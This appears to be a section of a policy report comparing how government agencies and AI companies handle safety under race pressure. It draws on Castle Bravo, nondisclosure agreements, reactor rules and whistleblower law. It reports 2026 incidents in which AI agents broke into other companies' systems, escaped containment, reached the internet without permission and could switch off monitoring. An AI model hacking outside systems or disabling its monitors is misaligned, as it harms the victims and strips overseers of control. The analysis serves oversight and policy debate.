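Employees may also keep quiet because they don't know their rights. Since 1988, almost every annual spending law has barred agencies from enforcing a nondisclosure agreement unless it states that it does not override employees' right to report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general, or any other whistleblower protection. This condition applies to the NSA, even though the whistleblower acts don't.

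In August 2026 the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NSA's Implementation of Whistleblower Protection Provisions in Nondisclosure Agreements* (2026) concluded that the agency had not fully complied with these provisions. The NSA could not produce a complete list of its agreements, so the inspectors searched and found five that the agency had written. Four did not mention whistleblower protections, and the fifth lacked the current wording. Five other documents implied a duty of secrecy without the required text, as did the template for the electronic forms that staff accept before seeing some of the most restricted information.

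Much of this looks like neglect, because no office was responsible for the agreements. But the inspector general's staff had already warned the NSA about possible problems, and the agency had not made the necessary changes. The inspectors did not look for anyone who had stayed silent because of the wording. Employees take whistleblower training every year, and the standard government forms that new staff sign contain the required text. The NSA agreed to all three recommendations, including one to find and correct its existing agreements.

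The problem is easy to fix. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission emailed 1,379 affected employees in December 2024 to explain their rights, and the agency's inspector general accepted that the email met its recommendation. A state lab could put the required text on the first page of every agreement, along with the phone number of someone cleared to hear classified complaints.

In May 2026 OPM proposed a standard secrecy agreement for employees across the government, covering what it calls confidential government information. Protect Democracy (2026), a nonprofit, objected that employees would censor themselves to avoid the penalties, and that inspectors general and Congress would learn less as a result. *Lawmakers, unions and civil society groups urge withdrawal of governmentwide NDA plan* (Wagner, 2026) reports that OPM received more than 30,000 comments. Critics include the Republican senator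 Chuck Grassley, who had asked for the NSA review (Government Executive, 2026).

In September, Virginia Democrats introduced a bill that would let federal whistleblowers sue if an agency disciplines them for breaking a nondisclosure agreement (Wagner 2026, *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*). An engineer at a state lab could sue only after her agency had punished her, so she would still have to decide whether to speak without knowing whether a court would side with her.

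## Does official caution survive a national race?

Unlike the FDA, which has no foreign rival trying to approve drugs first, a state AI lab would probably have a rival, since one of the main reasons people give for building such a lab is to beat China. Its officials could then be blamed for falling behind as well as for a disaster.

The official in the earlier example gains 5 from a good launch and loses 100 from a disaster, so she approves a launch only when the chance of disaster is below 4.8%. Suppose that holding a model back for more tests adds ten percentage points to the chance that a rival state overtakes her lab, and that she would also lose 100 if that happened. She then loses 10 on average by waiting, so she will accept a chance of disaster of up to 15/105, or 14%. If waiting added 65 points to the chance of being overtaken, she would accept up to 67%, the same as the founder of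 a startup.

Losing the race could also harm the public, so some extra risk may be justified. If losing would be as bad for society as a catastrophe (a harm of 10,000), the same delay would raise society's threshold from 1% to 11%. If losing would be a tenth as bad, society's threshold would rise only to 2%. The official's threshold would be 14% in both cases, because her career would end either way.

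### Whether a lead would buy time

In their Forethought note on merging Western labs, Hadshar and Davidson point out that a merged project could pool its computing power and get further ahead of China, which might make it easier to slow down later. For example, a lab that needs six months to make a model safe can take that time and still be ahead if its lead is nine months, but not if it is three.

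But China might merge its own labs in response, or try to slow the American project by blockading Taiwan. A government that has justified its project as a way to beat China may also find it politically hard to pause at the crucial moment, even with a longer lead than separate companies would have had. Hadshar and Davidson think merging the American labs would probably intensify the race with China, though they are very unsure about the overall effect of a merger. They also note that teams inside one project could race each other, and that separate companies have some reason to compete on safety and to look for flaws in one another's systems.

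A lead over rivals makes a lab safer only if officials are willing to use the extra time for safety, even as the lead shrinks. The United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons for most of the 1950s, so its testing programme is an example of how one government used a lead.

### Castle Bravo

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to put nuclear weapons under civilian control. The commission developed the bombs, tested them with the military and judged whether the tests were safe. After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, its scientific advisers recommended against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Their chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had run the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In January 1950, President Truman ordered the work to go ahead. In December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, and the charges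 against him included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The commissioners later voted four to one not to restore it. The majority cited his character and associations, but the case gave others reason to hesitate before recommending delay.

Concern about delay also strongly influenced decisions about testing. The commission wanted one extra test shot to prepare for its next series, Castle. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Memorandum for Mr. Lewis L. Strauss*, the commission was confident that the shot would be safe and promised stricter precautions than usual, but moving it to the Pacific might have caused a three-month delay.

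The first Castle test, Bravo, took place on 1 March 1954 at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which the United States governed as a United Nations trust territory. Planners expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it was 15. The fireball sucked up some ten million tons of coral, and radioactive debris fell on inhabited islands, including Rongelap, 110 miles away, and on 23 Japanese fishermen aboard the trawler Lucky Dragon. Nobody had moved the islanders beforehand, partly because a hydrogen bomb test in 1952 had produced little fallout, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014).

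Four days after the explosion, the commission's press office drafted a statement to use if reporters asked questions. It mentioned headaches and nausea among the people from Rongelap (Salisbury 1954, *Draft AEC-DOD Statement*). The statement the commission released on 11 March left out these symptoms. It described "routine atomic tests" and said that there were no burns and that everyone was well. Radiation burns can take two weeks to appear, so the claim about burns may have been true at the time. Montgomery (1954, *Press Release*) sent the text to units at the test site with an order not to tell the public anything more.

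The secret came out on 14 March, when the trawler reached port with a sick crew. On 31 March the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, gave the press a fuller account (Strauss (1954), in *Statement by Lewis L. Strauss*), much of which was misleading.

| What Strauss said | What later came out |
|---|---|
| The explosion was about double the estimate | It was two and a half times the estimate |
| The wind did not follow the forecast | A 2013 government study blamed the explosion at ground level, which threw up debris that quickly fell back |
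| The trawler must have been well inside the danger area | It was 14 miles outside |
| The task force evacuated the islanders promptly | It evacuated them two days later |
| The islanders seemed "well and happy" | 74 of them had radiation burns, and many lost hair |

The figure for burns comes from the Atomic Energy Commission's *Major Activities in the Atomic Energy Programs*, published in July 1954. The commission still expected no permanent harm. According to the Nuclear Museum, experts at the National Cancer Institute estimated in 2010 that fallout might account for 55% of all cancers among people who had lived on Rongelap. Nearly all of the dose there came from Bravo.

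The arms race gave the commission a respectable reason for silence, though any agency might play down an accident like this. Staff at the CDC had no foreign rival when they kept quiet about bird flu. Strauss began his account of Bravo with the Soviet bomb, and said he was leaving out anything that might compromise national security. The security concern was partly genuine, because the ash contained clues to the bomb's design. For the same reason, American specialists would not disclose its contents to the Japanese doctors treating the fishermen, one of whom died that September.

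The commission also kept testing. It exploded the second Castle bomb on 26 March, less than four weeks after Bravo, and Strauss remained chairman until his term ended in 1958. The military did correct the mistake that everyone could see, by enlarging the danger area tenfold. When India's prime minister called for a halt to testing, the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that the Soviet Union could cheat and so "neutralize" the American advantage. They wanted to protect the lead, whereas Hadshar and Davidson hope that a state lab would use its lead to gain time.

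In February 1955 the commission published the size of the contaminated area, about 7,000 square miles in which people's survival might have depended on evacuation or shelter (Strauss, 1955, in *The Effects of High-Yield Nuclear Explosions*). The Federation of American Scientists (1955) complained that this had taken almost a year. The rivalry was also the commission's reason for publishing, since Americans needed to know what a Soviet bomb could do to them. Competition can therefore make officials more open about a danger, but only when they think the enemy might expose their own public to it.

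### The pause of 1958 to 1961

Nuclear testing eventually stopped for almost three years. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from the end of October if the Soviet Union did the same. Strauss had argued against a ban, but Eisenhower's science advisers told him that a ban would leave the United States ahead for several years. This episode is the best historical support for the idea that a lead makes a pause easier. It also suggests that the decision to pause is more likely to come from above the agency than from inside it.

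The commission responded with 37 tests and safety experiments in Nevada in the seven weeks before the deadline. A state AI lab that expected a pause might likewise rush to finish its training runs.

Neither side resumed testing when the year ended, and the pause lasted until 1961, according to the Nevada National Security Site. The Soviet Union began testing again that September, and the United States followed two weeks later. In 1962 there were 62 tests in Nevada alone, according to the Site's *NTS 50th Anniversary Newsletter*. A 1963 treaty ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere. The outcry over the Bravo test had helped bring about the treaty, so a visible failure did make the programme safer, though it took nine years and protests around the world.

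Each side could also detect the other's large explosions from a distance, which made it easier to keep a promise to stop. It is much harder to tell from outside whether a data centre is training a dangerous model. Officials who could not check whether China had paused would have more reason to fear blame for pausing themselves.

### What nuclear analogies leave out

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) thinks comparing AI to nuclear weapons is useful in one respect, because both can give one person enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. She argues that the comparison is also misleading, because governments never gave bombs to the public. With AI, much of the harm could come after a lab releases a model, when other people misuse it.

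This difference makes the lessons of Bravo less comforting. Ending the tests also ended new fallout, but if a state lab stopped training new models, people could still use a dangerous one that had already leaked.

Officials have nonetheless embraced the Manhattan Project analogy. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to advanced AI, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons wants the government to have more time to deal with the dangers of AI, but the analogy makes that harder by treating lateness as the obvious failure. The original project is also a warning. Its scientists began work because they feared Germany would get the bomb first. By the end of 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near one, but the work went on, and only one scientist,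 Joseph Rotblat, left on grounds of conscience.

### The Pentagon's AI strategy

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent his senior staff an AI strategy, published by the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. He told them that moving too slowly was a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment", but didn't define "alignment". AI researchers use the word for making a model pursue the goals its developers intend, but in an office it can also mean getting every department to agree.

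The rest of the strategy makes his priorities clear on either reading. He listed testing and certification among the areas where staff should remove "blockers", and set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. He wanted the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. His AI office must report monthly on how quickly projects are moving.

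He also shifted the burden of justification to officials who refuse the AI office's requests for data. They must explain a refusal within seven days, while those who agree don't have to explain anything. Agreeing is now the safe choice for an official who wants to avoid blame, even if she suspects that the data shouldn't be shared.

Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the strategy for measuring success by how fast the military adopts AI. This is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also asked for measures of how much each system helps missions, but he didn't ask for any measures of safety. He also described failure as a way to learn faster, which might make staff more willing to admit mistakes.

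The strategy is about using AI, mostly from private companies, so it doesn't show exactly how the military would build a frontier model. But forecasters thought the military or an intelligence agency was almost as likely as a civilian body to run a government-led project, and such a project could start with rules like these.

The administration became more careful within five months. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes an order of 2 June that set up voluntary government reviews of the most capable models before release, and a memorandum four days later that required testing across the national security agencies. Klare attributes the change partly to evidence that advanced models had got around their guardrails. Officials in a race can respond to warning signs before a disaster. But the June memorandum also told agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid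 deployment", and the officials who decide which barriers are unnecessary may still be working to a deadline.

### Reactor rules and a deadline

The Energy Department might run a state lab if the military did not, and it has recently worked to a tight deadline on another dangerous technology. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to approve at least three experimental reactors, with the goal of starting a chain reaction in each by 4 July 2026. Research reactors usually take at least two years to build. The deadline was the country's 250th anniversary and was unrelated to a rival's progress, but it made lateness an equally visible failure.

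The department regulates these reactors itself, mostly through internal orders that it can change without consulting the public. Brumfiel (2026), in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*, revealed that the department had rewritten more than a dozen orders and shown them to the companies but not to the public. The new versions were about 750 pages shorter, a cut of roughly two-thirds. Seven security directives totaling more than 500 pages became one 23-page order. Some bans on releasing radioactive material became advice to avoid releasing it.

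Cutting pages of rules doesn't necessarily reduce safety. Army officers with more requirements than they could meet certified things that weren't true, and a shorter list might have made them more honest. The department also dropped the principle that operators should keep radiation as far below the legal limit as they reasonably can. Kathryn Huff, who used to run its nuclear energy office, agrees that regulators have sometimes applied the principle too strictly. The department says it has maintained its safety standards.

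Other changes are harder to defend. The new orders drop the requirement that an engineer take responsibility for each critical safety system, which resembled Rickover's insistence on one accountable person at Naval Reactors. The department also raised the radiation dose that triggers an accident investigation from two to four times the legal limit, according to NPR, so it will investigate fewer of the smaller accidents that could warn of a larger one. Each company can also get help from a "Concierge Team" whose members report directly to the energy secretary, which could put pressure on the staff who review the company's designs.

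The department published the orders in February, after Brumfiel's story and a formal request for their release (NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026)). It then met the deadline when the third reactor started on 30 June (U.S. Department of Energy 2026), and a fourth followed on the morning of 4 July. These were tests at almost no power, which produce very little radioactive material. They show that officials can meet a deadline, but they are weak evidence of how safe the reactors would be at full power.

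The effects may spread beyond the experimental reactors. In October the independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided to let companies that want to build commercial reactors rely on data from Energy Department and military projects (Patel 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*).

A government that wanted its AI lab to stay cautious in a race could write the most important limits into law. Hegseth's board can't waive requirements set by statute, and the Energy Department could not have repealed such a requirement in secret. Congress could still change the law if it thought China was about to win, but it would have to do so in public.

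## How private AI companies handle the same pressures

Officials who hide problems or rush to meet a deadline weaken the case for a state AI lab only if the companies it would replace behave better. The public learned a lot in 2026 about how companies behave, because several lost control of their own AI agents and had to explain what happened.

### What companies gain and lose

OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in June 2026, according to Entrepreneur's *Florida Is Suing Sam Altman and OpenAI Over Public Safety Risks*. When a company is preparing to sell shares, delaying a launch can drive customers to a rival and worry the investors who pay for its computers. Many AI researchers own shares in their employers, so they may also lose money when a launch is delayed.

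Companies also fear lawsuits, regulators and publicity bad enough to drive customers away. Once a company sells shares to the public, investors can sue it for misleading them about serious risks, so its lawyers have a reason to insist that it disclose those risks.

Liability has an advantage over the threat to an official's career because it grows with the harm, up to a point. Suppose a launch would earn OpenAI $20 billion but carried a 1% chance of an accident costing $5 billion. OpenAI could pay for all the damage, so its expected loss would equal the public's. If the accident would cost $5 trillion, the public's expected loss would be $50 billion. But OpenAI can't lose more than it is worth, about $850 billion, so its own expected loss would be about $8.5 billion and the launch would still look profitable.

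This assumes somebody sues and wins. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot when California sued in November. The Florida Attorney General's Office also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, alleging that he and the company put speed to market ahead of safety. If Florida won, founders would have to worry about losing more than their stake in the company. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT.

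A visible failure made OpenAI more careful. In late September, two months after it admitted that its agents had broken into another company, it paused training of its most advanced models. It then delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had safety concerns, according to Ortutay's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026).

OpenAI had been less careful before the break-in. Months earlier, two employees emailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time, according to a New York Times report that Marcus (2026) quotes in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. The engineers' warning on the night before the Challenger launch never reached the top of NASA, whereas OpenAI's executives received the warning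 and carried on.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 safety policy committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Officials in a national AI race could likewise argue that pausing would let China set the pace.

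In November, critics of Anthropic cited the decision when they organised a public statement calling the company "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). But Anthropic could make the change alone because the promise was not a law. A state lab could drop an internal policy just as easily and might not tell anyone. Anthropic published its new policy, whereas the Energy Department showed its rewritten reactor rules to the reactor companies and not to the public.

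### What came out, and who disclosed it

On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew whose agent it was. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face for help cancelling some stolen credentials it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). The next day OpenAI announced that its models were responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

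One day is much faster than the six weeks it took news of the bird flu shipment to reach the CDC's director. But OpenAI could have discovered the danger earlier. In August it published a technical report admitting that in May an internal team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026).

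OpenAI also let in investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a contractor spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and METR took no payment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mostly covers what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Its scope excluded earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's investigation of this one. The investigators could therefore explain the agents' behaviour much better than OpenAI's.

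Other companies soon had incidents of their own to disclose.

| What happened | When | When the public heard | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's model hacked three companies | May | 18 September | Google, after The Wall Street Journal asked |
| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian health statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | July | 16 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI on 21 July |
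| Anthropic's models hacked three organisations | During tests | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta's model hacked another company | During tests | 5 August | Meta |

Anthropic and Meta were the only developers in the table to come forward before a victim or a newspaper did. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. Meta's announcement came a week later and involved the same fault in a test environment run by Irregular, a security startup. Irregular had also run Google's tests, but Google said nothing for another six weeks. One company's disclosure can put pressure on its rivals, though Google's delay shows that they can resist it. There are probably many more cases, since METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

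California's lawsuit against OpenAI may make companies less open. The state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026) and alleges that OpenAI's agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, 2026). The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from risky practices.

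Some of the complaint's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications, including an October report that agents the company used internally had been able to switch off monitoring. A lawyer at a rival company could reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer. California also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, so hiding an incident carries a legal risk too, but only if someone finds out. Aviation regulators dealt with this problem by waiving penalties for pilots who report honest mistakes, but no such waiver protects AI companies from state attorneys general.

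### Whether staff can speak

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September. He warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. A senior official probably could not say that about his own agency's programme and keep his job.

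By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

When employees resign to raise an alarm, the lab loses some of the people most worried about its safety. Companies can also make it expensive for them to speak out. Under OpenAI's exit agreements until 2024, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after Vox reported on them.

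Staff who stay have less protection than most federal employees, at least on paper. No general federal law covers an employee of a private company who reports a danger that breaks no rule. California partly filled this gap in 2025 with SB 53, which applies to companies that train the largest AI models. Its strictest duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law, as California passed it, lists four kinds:

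- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon, results in actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

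The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so the first and third don't apply, and the others are open to dispute. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty under this law to report one of the most serious AI incidents so far. It later asked California to strengthen the law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026). European rules may not cover the incident either, because the main model involved was a research model that OpenAI used only internally (Constantin, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

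SB 53 also bans retaliation, but only against employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who found deleted safety tests while working on something else might not be protected. The law covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to a newspaper. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem, which might help with the common complaint that nothing happens after a report. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about a millionth of OpenAI's valuation, so any deterrence would have to come mostly from publicity.

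The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with bipartisan support, would go further. It would protect contractors as well as employees who report a company's failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if the company had broken no law. They would complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department took too long. Companies could not use contracts to make staff waive these rights. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

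### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six METR staff get company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't stop METR publishing, but it can insist on removing information in narrow categories, such as customer data. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

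METR's first results came in November. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version of the same report put its central estimate just below two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version called this estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

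METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public wording was accurate but more reassuring than its private report, and governments often word their public statements in the same way. Outsiders know about the difference because METR read both versions.

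Outsiders still can't check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could have helped other developers. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR staff have close social ties to AI companies and that Anthropic can withdraw their access at any time. The second objection is stronger. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but bank examiners have legal powers and the bank can't remove them.

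OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

The assessors' access is narrower than Altman had promised. None of them can read OpenAI staff's internal Slack messages, according to a researcher quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

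Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge. The restrictions would probably have mattered in the months before the break-in, because employees who wanted to tell an assessor that executives had dismissed their warnings might have had to let the company know they were talking.

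### What a classified state lab would lose and gain

Moving frontier AI into a secret government lab would weaken most of the checks that exposed these problems and add others.

| Check | At a private company | At a classified state lab |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | States, customers and investors can sue, and judges can demand documents | People can sue only as far as Congress allows, and the government can withhold secrets |
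| Rival firms | Their disclosures can expose shared problems | None in the same country, if the lab replaced them |
| Departing staff | Can talk, within their contracts | Can say they are worried, but not give secret reasons |
| Outside evaluators | Come by invitation and can lose their access | Need security clearances and might not be able to publish |
| Inspectors general | None | Have a legal right to documents, but the president can fire them |
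| Congress | Can hold hearings and demand evidence | Also controls the budget and can hear secret evidence |

The biggest loss with a state lab may be accountability in court. The law that lets people sue the federal government for negligence excludes harm from officials' policy judgments. People who lived downwind of the Nevada nuclear tests sued, and in 1984 a federal judge awarded damages to some of them. An appeals court overturned the awards in 1987 because it classed decisions about the tests as policy judgments. Congress created a compensation scheme in 1990, almost forty years after the tests began. Even when someone wins a case like this, the Treasury usually pays, so the agency's own budget doesn't suffer.

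A departing employee would also have less freedom than Coxon had. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book because he had not submitted it for review, although the government did not claim in the case that the book contained any secrets. Robinson could complain about OpenAI's safety reports to people who had read them, but a classified lab might not publish any.

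A victim outside the government could still speak up, as Hugging Face did, though officials might ask it to keep quiet for national security reasons. The commercial reason for removing evidence from METR's report would be weaker if the lab had no competitors, but officials could still remove the same evidence to keep it from China.

The new checks can be powerful. In 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee began studying the CIA's secret detention and interrogation programme. Its staff went through more than six million pages of records and concluded that the agency had misled Congress and the White House. No private evaluator has had that much access to an AI company. But CIA officers searched computers that the committee's staff were using, and the public did not see a summary of the findings until December 2014. By comparison, METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack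 within about seven weeks.

If Congress set up a state lab, it could preserve some of the existing checks. It could let people sue the government for harm caused by the lab's models, and give a few non-government evaluators security clearances and a legal right to publish their conclusions.
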